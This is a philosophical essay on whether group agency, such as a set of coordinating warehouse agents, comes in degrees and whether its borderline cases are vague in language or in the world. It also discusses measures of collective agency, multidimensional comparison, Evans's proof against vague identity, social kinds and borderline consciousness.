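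Smith holds that language has many acceptable interpretations and that nothing selects one of them. The sentence might have the value 11/21 at c = 53 on one interpretation and 12/21 on another. Williams explains that Smith distinguishes this unsettledness from vagueness. Supervaluationists also have many interpretations, but on each of theirs the sentence changes abruptly from false to true, whereas on each of Smith's its value changes smoothly. Smith can therefore avoid choosing between 11/21 and 12/21, but must use two kinds of indeterminacy to explain one borderline case.

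Vagueness probably does not require such smoothness. Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, describes a friend waiting for someone due for lunch soon after midday. The degree of truth of "He's late" might jump from 0.6 to 0.8 at quarter past, because people pay attention to quarter hours, and "late" would still be vague. "Group agent" could have a similar jump if people attached special importance to sharing more than half of all decisions. Smith's principle may therefore describe many vague terms without defining vagueness.

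It is also not obvious that avoiding abrupt changes takes many values. Cobreros and colleagues argue that three are enough if the middle one means "both true and false". From 63 to 62, the sentence would go from true to both true and false, so it would still be true in one respect. Smith objects that nothing can be very close to both truth and falsity. Cobreros and colleagues reply that the range of greys borders on both black and white. In their system, each small step is valid, but one cannot chain the steps together. With three values, there is no need to explain why the value is 11/21, but the middle range still has an exact cutoff at each end.

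Another response is to accept that the sentence has an exact degree of truth that nobody can know. In *Fuzzy Epistemicism* (2010), MacFarlane argues that even someone who accepts a form of epistemicism has a reason to adopt many truth values, and that the combination improves on both views. Suppose the sentence is completely false up to some value of c, and the designer of the warehouses cannot tell whether that value is 41, 42 or 43. If the degree of truth then rises by 1/21 per decision, at c = 53 it is 12/21, 11/21 or 10/21. She doesn't know which, but she knows that the sentence is roughly half true.

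MacFarlane's discussion of belief suggests why someone might want both parts of this view. Being unsure whether a coin has landed heads feels different from being pulled both ways about whether a man is bald. Ignorance explains the first attitude and partial truth explains the second, and the designer may have both at once. Her ignorance is also easier to accept than the classical epistemicist's, since being off by one shared decision makes her wrong about the degree of truth by only 1/21. But she still has to explain why the rise begins after 42 rather than 41, and the complexity of linguistic use explains this no better than it explained a single cutoff. MacFarlane later argued against hidden boundaries of every kind.

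## Whether there is a true degree of agency

Suppose one set of a hundred warehouses is at c = 70 and another at c = 95. On the degree theorist's values, "The hundred are a group agent" is completely true of both, since its degree of truth reaches 1 at c = 63. But the second set settles more of its business jointly, and in that respect it is more of an agent. A system's degree of agency is how much of some agency-making feature it has. This can keep rising after the degree of truth has reached 1, just as one clearly tall man can be taller than another.

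The same amount of a feature can also make a description true to different degrees, depending on the standard. A man of 178 cm is clearly tall for a jockey and clearly not tall for a basketball player. If the standard for "agent" varies in a similar way, a group could be clearly an agent for an insurer's purposes and only doubtfully one for a court's, without any change in the group.

Degrees of agency don't require degrees of truth. An epistemicist who rejects degrees of truth can still say that one group is more of an agent than another, just as one person is taller than another.

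A third kind of comparison is easy to confuse with both. *Metalinguistic gradability* explains sentences such as "Ann is more a linguist than a philosopher" as expressing how committed the speaker is to different interpretations of the words. Someone who calls the garden group "more an agent than an aggregate" may likewise mean only that "agent" is the better word, without attributing any amount of agency to the group.

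### "Bent" and "tall"

Linguists distinguish adjectives by where their standard lies. "Bent" has a minimum standard, so anything with some bend in it is bent. "Tall" has a floating standard, which depends on the people being compared. One way to tell the two kinds apart is by what a comparison implies. If one wire is more bent than another, it is bent, but Ann can be taller than Bob and still be short.

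Even "bent" is more complicated than this. Dinges (2023) notes that on the linguist Christopher Kennedy's widely assumed account, any bend above zero makes a stick bent. Almost no stick is perfectly straight, so "The stick is bent" should be almost uninformative, and "The stick is straight" should almost never be true. Ordinary speakers don't judge these sentences that way. Defenders of the account reply that people speak loosely.

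The distinction matters in the debate about consciousness. Some theorists hold that it makes no sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another, because "conscious", in the sense of there being something it is like to be the creature, doesn't allow degrees. Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that the question does make sense and that "conscious" sometimes works like "bent". On that reading, a creature with any consciousness at all is conscious, and having only dim experience doesn't make it a borderline case. How the word works doesn't settle whether creatures really differ in how conscious they are. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee argues that this depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, though most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees.

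If "agent" works like "bent", any amount of agency is enough, so the warehouses become a group agent where the amount of agency first rises above zero. That point need not be c = 1, because sharing the choice of packing tape may add coupling without adding any agency. If "agent" works like "tall", there is no such privileged point, so speakers have to supply a standard, and they may leave it imprecise even if they can measure agency exactly.

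The same test gives some evidence that "agent", though a noun, is closer to "tall" than to "bent". "The garden group is more of an agent than the passengers on a bus" sounds true even to someone who doubts that the garden group is an agent. If "agent" worked like "bent", the sentence would imply that the group is an agent. The evidence is weak, though, because "more of an agent" may just mean "closer to being an agent", as a half-built house is more of a house than a pile of bricks.

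Some philosophers have argued that, strictly speaking, only what is optimally rational counts as "rational". Vayrynen (2026) replies in *High Standards* that the word requires a high standard but not perfection. If being an agent requires being rational, then on the strictest reading no human being would be an agent, let alone a company. Anyone who ties agency to rationality therefore needs something like Vayrynen's view or a lower standard.

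### Treating a group as one rational chooser

None of this provides a way to measure agency. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose one for groups. On their account, a group is a collective agent to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational chooser with a goal. This resembles Dennett's test of useful predictions, but it specifies exactly what the predictions must get right.

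The account starts from causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for how each variable depends on the others. An intervention replaces one of these rules. In a causal game, some variables are decisions, and the model also specifies how each decision-maker's policy would change if other parts of the world worked differently. A decision-maker is an agent with a certain goal if its policy stays rational for that goal under every intervention on the rest of the model. "Rational" usually means that no other policy would do better on average, given what everyone else does.

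A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees isn't an agent with the goal of keeping the room warm, because it would follow the same rule if someone rewired the heater to blow cold air. A person who wanted a warm room would change the rule.

The definition is too easy to satisfy if any goal is allowed. If a goal gives every outcome the same score, no policy does better than any other, so every policy is rational and even a rock is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that this description makes no false predictions, but it makes no informative ones either. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy changes in response to at least one change elsewhere in the model. This condition excludes the rock and the thermostat, but on its own it counts a machine that switches to a random new rule whenever someone touches its wiring as a non-trivial agent, since a goal that scores all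 outcomes equally makes those switches rational too. A useful test must also require a goal that some outcomes serve better than others.

The step from individuals to groups uses abstraction. A simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the simple model. A group is a collective agent if a model that replaces its members with one agent is an abstraction of the model that includes them all.

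Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common machine learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor picks actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a single-step version, the pair is equivalent to one agent that maximises reward.

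Two agents with the same goal may fail to be one agent. Suppose each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent choosing for both would pick 1 for each. But if both agents have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there, and treating them as one agent then gives the wrong prediction. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on which notion of rationality its members follow.

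Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere and the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. For example, a hundred thermostats with fixed rules do not form a non-trivial agent, no matter how one wires them together.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to measure how close different groups come. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, with between 99 and 412 in each. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is

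aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore gain from some pollution at home and lose from pollution overall.

The interventions lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. For each one, Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the pollution levels the votes would produce. They then tried to predict those levels using a model with only five agents, one per country, each with a goal of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences alter the countries' goals, and tested it on 500 more.

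They compared three voting methods. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total satisfaction. In median voting, the country chooses the middle vote. In random dictator voting, a citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention, which are averaged over many draws for random dictator.

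| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' satisfaction, which has exactly the form that the model assumes for the country's goal, so the model is exactly right by construction. The missing 5% in the first figure of the last column comes from the network's imperfect learning. A better network would have reduced it, so the figure can't be the amount of agency that this voting method gives a country.

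The scores also depend on the baseline and the interventions. Lowering a by at most 0.1 from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65 has a limited effect on pollution. Larger changes would have made the baseline's predictions worse and could have raised the scores without any change in how the countries vote. For median voting, the model also assumes that the country's goal has the same form as a citizen's and that interventions at home affect only one part of it. The voting method guarantees neither assumption, but the 88.6% suggests that both are close to true for this population.

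The result for random dictator is the hardest to interpret. Once the lot has picked a citizen, the country does whatever that citizen wants, so it acts exactly like a single rational chooser. The five-agent model does badly because it can't predict who will be picked. If the model included the draw, each country could be described exactly as one agent. One could still call a country whose goals change with every draw a poor agent, since Pettit expects a group agent's purposes to outlast a single occasion, but the score reflects this only because the modellers left the draw out.

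The score measures how well a description fits, not how much agency there is. A country in the simulation can fit the one-agent model perfectly although it only decides how much to pollute. A real state that runs courts, schools and an army would probably fit any such model less well and still be more of an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

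### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this sort. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue them. Checking each of these four conditions, they say, first requires a decision that the system itself does not determine. They call the four decisions together a reference frame.

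The first decision is where to draw the boundary. If a person uses a stick, the agent could be the person alone or the person and the stick together. The second decision is which causal variables to include, since one choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. For example, a model of a country could include or leave out the dictator's name.

The third decision is what counts as a real goal. One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding these goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. The fourth decision is what counts as adjusting. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adjusting, but not if only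 a change in its rule does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. The first claim is more convincing than the second. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moves at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both statements are true. A degree of agency could be relative in the same way and still be a fact about a group. But the choice of frame is arbitrary only if no frame is better than another, and a frame in which rocks try to convince people is plainly a bad one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide.

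If that guide excludes the silly frames but leaves several sensible ones, those play much the same role as a supervaluationist's precisifications. Some comparisons of agency will hold in all of them. It is hard, for example, to think of a sensible frame in which a village chess club is more of an agent than a national postal service. Other comparisons will depend on the frame.

### Combining several dimensions

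Even within one frame, agency may have several dimensions. Suppose three matter: range (how many kinds of situation a group can deal with), reliability (how consistently it carries out its decisions) and persistence (how well it keeps its goals when its members change). Here are scores out of ten for three imaginary systems.

| System | Range | Reliability | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | 9 | 6 | 3 |
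| Religious order | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Team of trading programs | 3 | 9 | 6 |

One might try to find which of the three systems is the most of an agent by comparing them in pairs and ranking one above another if it scores higher on most of the dimensions. The council scores higher than the order on range and reliability, the order scores higher than the trading programs on range and persistence, and the trading programs score higher than the council on reliability and persistence. This method therefore ranks the council above the order, the order above the trading programs, and the trading programs above the council, so no system comes out as the most of an agent.

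D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, show that the problem is general. They study words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which apply to something depending on how it does on several dimensions, and suggest that nouns can work the same way. Their main tool is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences, with dimensions in place of people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Arrow required a procedure to handle any set of coherent individual rankings, to respect unanimity, to let no single person always decide, and to compare two options using only people's preferences between those two. For agency, the last condition means that the trading programs' scores can't affect whether the council outranks the order.

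Arrow also assumed that the procedure uses only the order of the options in each ranking, and that it produces a complete overall ranking without cycles. No procedure meets all of his conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of dimensions. If every condition applied to "agent", one thing could be more of an agent than another in some respect, but not overall.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that this result doesn't apply to most words, since people seem to talk sensibly about overall health. One response is to accept circular rankings, but few philosophers would say that A can be more of an agent than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Another is to rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some. This rule never gives an absurd ranking, but it doesn't rank any of the three systems in the table above another.

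For D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the most natural way out is to use more than the rankings on each dimension. If the scores in the table are meaningful numbers, we can multiply each score by a weight for its dimension and add up the results. With a weight of ½ on range and ¼ on each of the others, the council gets 6.75, the order 6 and the trading programs 5.25. Moving the ½ to reliability puts the trading programs first, and moving it to persistence puts the order first. To choose among these weightings, we would have to know how much extra reliability makes up for a given loss of range, and nothing in the use of "agent" seems to settle that.

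Adding may also be the wrong operation. On List and Pettit's account, a system without any goals is not an agent, however accurate its representations are, yet a weighted sum would still give it a high score. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss another rule, which multiplies the scores and uses exponents as weights, so that a zero on any weighted dimension makes the total zero. This suits conditions that are each necessary. But the exponents are as hard to choose as the weights, and multiplying requires each dimension to have a meaningful zero. Combining the dimensions is harder still if persistence can only be ranked while range can be counted. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel point to Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that plausible conditions on combining different types of scale are inconsistent.

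D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons with such words are often themselves vague. We can build a sorites series for them by supposing that the religious order stays the same while the council slowly becomes less reliable. At the start the council may be more of an agent than the order, and at the end it is less of one, but no single lapse seems to reverse the ranking. Their framework is neutral about the nature of this vagueness. An epistemicist could say that one weighting is correct but nobody can know which.

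Many comparisons hold under every sensible weighting of the dimensions. If the procedure works equally well throughout, the warehouse agents at c = 95 match or exceed those at c = 70 on every dimension, so every sensible weighting ranks them at least as high. Range, reliability and persistence come in real degrees, and when they rank two groups the same way, there is a real fact about which group is more of an agent. It is doubtful that each group also has one exact total degree of agency.

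### Where the scale begins

Even if researchers agreed on a frame, a set of dimensions and a way to combine them, and could measure a group's degree of agency exactly, they would still not know where agency begins. Similarly, "tall" is vague even though height can be measured exactly. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account uses one element to rank the cases and another to set how high a case must rank for the term to apply, so an exact ranking doesn't settle the cutoff.

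If "agent" has a minimum standard, the scale could supply the boundary only if its zero means "no agency". Zero on a scale of bends does mean "no bend", because it is perfectly straight. But zero on Jørgensen and colleagues' scale means that the one-agent model predicts no better than the assumption that nothing changes. A worse baseline could have put random dictator above zero, and a better one could have put median voting below it, but nobody would say that the countries had gained or lost agency as a result.

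The multiplying rule has a more natural zero, where one of the necessary conditions is completely absent. Any system that meets every condition at least a little would then be an agent. The garden group would count, since it has a goal, some shared knowledge of its plants and a method of choosing them. A robot that rights only green bottles that have fallen to the left would probably count too. But it is unclear whether a sunflower represents the sun or merely reacts to light, and more observation of sunflowers seems unlikely to settle this. If it is vague whether a system has any representation at all, it is also vague whether its degree of agency is above zero.

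A low threshold would also leave most of the original question unanswered. Someone who wants to know whether the garden group can make a promise would learn that it is an agent, but not whether it is enough of an agent to keep its word from one season to the next, and "enough" has borderline cases too.

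## Whether the indeterminacy is in our words or in the groups

Suppose a researcher knows everything about the hundred warehouse agents at c = 50, including every message they have sent and how each would respond to any change. If it is still indeterminate whether they are a group agent, the indeterminacy could come from the word "agent", which nobody has made exact, or from the group itself.

### Indecision about words

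Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, attributes all vagueness to semantic indecision, meaning that "we never quite made up our minds" what our words apply to. On this view, the facts about the hundred are settled. They definitely share at least 43 kinds of decision and do not share 53. People have never chosen which of these exact properties "group agent" stands for, and Lewis thinks trying to make such choices would be useless.

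Lewis was writing about clouds and cats, whose edges are unclear. He rejects vague objects mainly because semantic indecision explains the same facts without them. He also doubts that he can conceive of a vague object. When he tries, he pictures something precise instead: many precise objects, one precise object with a secret boundary, or an object whose presence fades with distance.

Bertrand Russell made a stronger objection in 1923, that only representations can be vague or precise. Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, replies that physical things can certainly have blurred boundaries, whether or not we call them "vague". Russell's argument is also a problem for his own side, because if only representations can be precise, nobody can say that the world itself is precise.

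### Unsettledness in the world

Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, defend the opposite view, that the world itself can be unsettled. Their example is Fred, a foetus at a stage where it is indeterminate whether he has the mental capacities of a person. On their view, Fred either is a person or is not, with no third status in between, but the world does not settle which.

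Barnes and Williams model indeterminacy in the world with complete descriptions of reality. At c = 50, two descriptions might agree on every message and ruling, but only one describes the hundred as a group agent. If neither determinately misdescribes reality, the hundred's status is indeterminate. This resembles supervaluationism, but it uses ways of making the world exact instead of ways of making a word exact. Barnes and Williams also hold that exactly one description is correct, although it is unsettled which one, so every sentence is true or false. Since they don't equate truth with truth on every description, they can keep the disquotational principle.

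Barnes and Williams treat this unsettledness as basic, as some philosophers treat possibility or the passage of time. To tell where a particular case of indeterminacy comes from, they suggest asking whether any could remain if all the words involved were exact. If we give "group agent" a threshold of 53, the hundred at c = 50 are clearly not a group agent, and nothing remains unsettled. Someone who thinks the indeterminacy is in the world has to say that this only changes the subject. That is right only if agency is a single property distinct from all the threshold properties, so that even a perfectly exact word for it would leave the case open. A blurred natural division between agents and other things might provide such a property, but nothing in the warehouse example suggests that there is such a division.

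### An unclear property or an unclear thing

So far, we have treated the hundred as a group that exists and is indeterminately an agent, much as Fred exists and is indeterminately a person. A harder claim is that it is indeterminate whether a further thing, the group agent, exists. Keil reports an objection, which Peter van Inwagen states but does not accept, that only something that exists can be a borderline case, so nothing can be a borderline case of existing. Lewis argued that it cannot be vague whether some things compose a further thing, because it would then be vague how many things exist, and we can say how many things exist without using any vague words.

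Which claim applies depends on what groups are. Some philosophers think a group is a concrete material thing made up of its members. If any collection of members makes up such a thing, the hundred already do so at c = 0, and coupling gives this existing thing a new property, so the harder claim doesn't arise. The same is true of a company registered on Monday with no staff or plans, if registration is enough to create a company. The company then exists from Monday and may gradually become an agent over the following year.

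The harder claim does arise if a group agent is distinct from everything its members make up and cannot exist without being an agent. A company that outlives all its staff seems to be distinct from them. And if its continuing goals and procedures make it the same company over the years, it doesn't exist until it has some. On this account, if it is indeterminate whether the hundred have formed an agent, it is also indeterminate whether a 101st thing exists.

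Lewis would resist the first of these conditions. He thinks something whose matter changes, such as a cat, consists of temporal parts, each identical to a temporal part of the matter that makes up the cat at the time. A company would likewise consist of this year's staff during this year, next year's staff during next year, and so on. It would not be a further thing, and the only open question would be which of these series the word "company" covers. This account works less well for the library and parks committees, which have the same nine members. If the committees begin and end together, they consist of the same temporal parts, yet they have separate budgets and conflicting aims. Anyone who counts them as two has some reason to think committees are further things.

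Lewis also admits that semantic indecision requires candidates for us to be undecided between, and that anyone who denies that such candidates exist will need vague objects. Someone who thinks that no candidate for the group agent exists until the members are well enough organised is in this position. On Barnes and Williams's approach, such a person can say that one complete description of reality includes a 101st thing and another does not. This avoids the objection about borderline cases of existing, because it does not require an object that only doubtfully exists.

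### Evans's proof and two groups that merge

A similar problem arises when two group agents become one. Suppose fifty northern warehouses form one group agent and fifty southern warehouses form another. The two groups then begin to make decisions jointly, one kind of decision at a time, until a single procedure governs all hundred warehouses. Let "North" name whatever group agent runs the northern warehouses halfway through this process, and "South" whatever group agent runs the southern ones at that point. It seems indeterminate whether there is then one group agent or two, and therefore whether North is South.

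Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, offers a one-page proof against the idea that vague objects in the world could make an identity indeterminate. Applied to the merger, it runs as follows:

1. It is indeterminate whether North is South.
2. So South has the property of being indeterminately identical to North.
3. It is not indeterminate whether North is North.
4. So North does not have the property that South has in line 2.
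5. Identical things have all the same properties (Leibniz's law), so North is not South.

Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, points out that line 5 contradicts line 1 only if North and South, if distinct, must be determinately distinct. Evans deals with this by putting "definitely" in front of each of the first four lines, and so concludes that North is definitely not South. But this requires a logic in which it is never indeterminate whether something is indeterminate, so anyone who accepts higher-order vagueness can object.

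The main reply is that "North" and "South" are imprecise names, so line 2 does not follow from line 1. If one agent runs all hundred warehouses, both names refer to it, and it is determinately identical to itself. If there are two agents, the names refer to determinately distinct things. Either way, nothing has the property in line 2. Line 1 is true only because the names can be made precise in either way. As Heagren explains, supervaluationist accounts of vague names place the indeterminacy in the relation between a name and what it refers to.

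Evans need not object to this reply. According to a University of Manchester summary of Lewis's letters, Lewis thought the proof was an argument for locating vagueness in language. On Lewis's reading, Evans accepts that identity statements can be indeterminate when their names are imprecise, and the proof shows what goes wrong if we place the indeterminacy in the world instead.

Williams (2006) tries to block the proof without giving up worldly indeterminacy, by arguing that vagueness in the world can make reference indeterminate. In the merger, "North" might be an imprecise name because it is indeterminate in the world whether there are one or two agents. Line 2 still does not follow, but the indeterminacy now originates in the groups. Priest instead describes a model in which two vague objects coincide on one way of making them exact and differ on another. In this model, we cannot always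 swap names for the same thing in statements about what is determinate, so the proof fails. This restricts Leibniz's law, which many philosophers regard as central to the idea of identity.

The example depends on naming the agents halfway through the merger. If "North" and "South" had named the two original agents, they would have named two different things, which cannot later become identical. The question would then be which of the original agents, if either, survives the merger. Keil warns that many supposed examples of vague identity are really about this kind of survival.

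Evans's proof does not apply to the hundred at c = 50 if they are an existing group that indeterminately has a property. The proof applies Leibniz's law to a claim that one thing is indeterminately identical to another, and this case requires no such claim. The proof is a problem for worldly indeterminacy about how many agents there are in a merger, but not for worldly indeterminacy about whether a given group is an agent.

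### Whether people's attitudes make social kinds vague

Groups may differ from clouds because people help to create them. Richardson (2024), in *Social Construction and Indeterminacy*, argues that this gives social facts a worldly indeterminacy of their own. Suppose a philosophy club decides that its members must have taken at least one philosophy class. The only course Ana has taken that might count is on logic for programmers, and it is indeterminate whether "philosophy class" covers it. Meeting the condition is what makes someone a member, so Ana's membership could be determinate only if it were determinate whether she meets the condition. It isn't, so her membership is indeterminate. Richardson concludes that the indeterminacy, which began in the club's words, has become part of the social world.

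Richardson calls this indeterminacy derivative because it can depend entirely on determinate facts about people's judgments. If he is right, a complete and exact description of everyone involved might not settle every fact about their group.

People's attitudes can leave social facts open in several ways. A residents' association may regard itself as a single body while the city treats its members as forty separate households. The founders of a cooperative may have agreed on how to buy tools but never discussed loans. People may decide whether something is a church or a business by how closely it resembles familiar examples, but have no rule for cases that resemble both.

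A supervaluationist can accept that Ana's membership is indeterminate without placing the indeterminacy in the world, since every way of making "philosophy class" exact also makes "member of the club" exact. Richardson objects that this links the truth of two sentences but leaves out the fact that membership depends on what the club decided. But a supervaluationist can reply that "membership depends on what the club decided" is true on every precisification, and therefore supertrue. Richardson's argument therefore doesn't rule out a linguistic explanation.

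His case against epistemicism is stronger. A club might admit everyone who pays and exclude everyone who has never attended, but say nothing about people who attend without paying. There seems to be no hidden fact about whether those people are members. Williamson could conclude that they are not, by his rule that a simple sentence is false if nothing makes it true. But the club, like Wright's hiring committee, may not have decided yet.

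*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) takes the opposite view, that kinds fixed by collective attitudes leave no room for vagueness. It assumes that if our attitudes determine what counts as money, we have infallible access to the conditions for being money and to which things meet them. The word "money" could then have no unclear cases and no unknown boundary. Richardson's worldly vagueness could not arise either, since our judgments would have no vagueness for the world to inherit. But money plainly is vague, and even experts disagree about it. The Bank of England excludes shares in money market funds from its measure of money, while the European Central Bank includes them. The paper concludes that collective attitudes do not fix what belongs to a social kind. It prefers to treat kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism,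 which allows for unclear cases.

This argument assumes too much, because people can know what rule they set without knowing everything that satisfies it. Everyone in a club may know that members must attend "regularly", because they chose that rule, and still be unable to say whether someone who came to five of the twelve meetings is a member. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, claims only that we are protected from certain kinds of ignorance and error about our own institutions, which is compatible with doubt about borderline cases.

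In *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, Franda presents a dilemma for realists, who think social kinds such as recessions have boundaries independent of what anyone thinks. These kinds seem vague. If the vagueness is in the kinds themselves, realists have to accept vagueness in the world, which Franda considers problematic because of Evans's proof. If it is only in our concepts, the real kinds must have other boundaries that social scientists have not yet discovered, so most of the kinds they study are not real. Franda concludes that people construct social kinds.

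Realists have an answer to each half of the dilemma. Evans's proof concerns identity, so it gives no direct reason to deny that an economy can be indeterminately in recession. And if the vagueness is in our concepts, it doesn't follow that there is a single real boundary to discover. There may be many exact properties, such as a fall in output lasting at least five months or at least six, none of which depends on what people think about recessions. It could be indeterminate which of these "recession" refers to, and economists could still study them all.

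### Whether group agency depends on what people think of it

A group can meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. In this respect, group agency is more like a recession, which can happen without anyone recognizing it, than like club membership, which depends on being accepted as a member. The warehouse agents at c = 100 would be a group agent even if their owners had never noticed the shared procedure, and passengers on a bus could sign a declaration that they are a single agent without becoming one.

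Legal status is different, since a court or legislature can confer it. A legislature could make every garden group a legal person without changing how any of them makes decisions. Richardson's argument may therefore apply to whether a group has legal standing or who belongs to it, even if not to whether the group is an agent in List and Pettit's sense.

Human group agents still depend on another kind of attitude, because Pettit requires members to go along intentionally with what the group requires. In the garden group, it may be unsettled whether the two neighbours who ignored the second vote still accept the group's decisions. If so, the group's status is unclear partly because its members' attitudes are unclear, and making the word "agent" exact would not change that. One would also have to make "accept" exact, or else hold that the neighbours' own minds are unsettled. The warehouse agents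 don't have this problem, because the procedure's settings show exactly which decisions they share. At c = 50, the only open question is how much sharing is enough. Lewis's explanation is that nobody has decided what "enough" means, and this requires no unsettled facts about the group.

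## Why some philosophers hold that consciousness cannot be vague

The warehouses' status at c = 50 may be unsettled only because nobody has decided how much sharing is enough. Few people would say the same about whether a fish on a hook feels anything, since that doesn't seem to depend on how people decide to use a word. Many philosophers hold that such a question must always have a definite answer.

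These philosophers mean phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A felt pain is a conscious state, but a person's knowledge of who was president in 2010 is not conscious when she isn't thinking about it.

Some philosophers hold that it is never indeterminate whether a creature is having any experience at all. Other things about experience can still be unclear. Someone can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles. Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, describes a dental patient whose anaesthetic has only begun to work. It may be indeterminate whether she feels pain or just pressure, but she definitely feels something. Experience can also be faint, but Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*,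 compares consciousness to a light, which is on if it gives off any light at all. This treats "conscious" much as the standard account treats "bent", which applies to anything with any bend in it.

Earthworms move purposefully but have very simple nervous systems, and nobody can say whether they are conscious. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that this leaves open whether it is indeterminate that earthworms are conscious or whether we just can't tell.

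Very quiet sounds are a harder test. Suppose someone listens to fainter and fainter tones until she is unsure whether she hears anything. Tye once used this example to support borderline consciousness, but he now thinks that when the tones stop she hears silence, which is also an experience. He cites a 2023 experiment in which people judged one long silence to last longer than two short silences of the same total length, an illusion that also occurs with sounds. This is some evidence that people can hear silence, but the participants were awake and listening, so it doesn't show what happens as someone falls asleep, when hearing itself may stop.

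### Trying to imagine a borderline state

The main support for the claim is that borderline consciousness seems impossible to imagine. We can imagine that a garden snail has some dull experience or that it has none, but anything we imagine in between turns out to be another dull experience. Even philosophers who believe in borderline cases have this difficulty. In *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious species, but admits that he cannot make sense of the alternative. He can picture a man going bald, or a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but not a creature for which it is vague whether it has experience.

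By 2023, Schwitzgebel had concluded that trying to imagine a borderline conscious state is self-defeating. Imagining a conscious state in the relevant way means imagining what it is like to be in it. But if there is definitely something it is like to be in a state, the state is definitely conscious. So anyone who imagines what a state is like has imagined a definitely conscious state, and this method would miss borderline cases even if they existed.

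We would fail to picture borderline states of consciousness whether or not they existed, so the failure is not evidence against them. Schwitzgebel adds that we can conceive of things without picturing them. Imaginary numbers, for example, involve no contradiction and physicists use them, even though nobody can count 3*i* sheep.

This reply explains why we cannot imagine borderline consciousness from the inside, but it leaves us with very little idea of what such a state is. Schwitzgebel accepts this and thinks a better theory would help. If we knew, for example, that a global workspace of one size always produces consciousness and one a thousand units smaller never does, we could study the sizes in between and get used to the idea of borderline consciousness.

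### Antony's argument

Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, tries to support the intuition by asking what it takes to conceive of borderline cases in general. The core of the argument, as Schwitzgebel reports it, is roughly this:

1. To grasp a vague concept fully, one must be able to conceive of a series of cases in which some feature changes gradually, from clear non-cases through borderline cases to clear cases.
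2. For "conscious state", this feature must either imply consciousness or be physical or functional.
3. A feature that implies consciousness cannot run through the series, because nonconscious states do not have it.
4. A physical or functional feature cannot play this role either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between theories.
5. Therefore, our concept of a conscious state is not vague.

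For "bald", the feature in line 1 is the amount of hair. Having a point of view is an example for line 3, since whatever has one is already conscious. Antony also considers the intensity and duration of an experience, but a faint or brief experience is still an experience. Line 4 depends on the fact that materialists, dualists and idealists use the same concept of consciousness even though they disagree about what consciousness is. If the concept included some amount of brain activity, dualists and idealists would be contradicting themselves.

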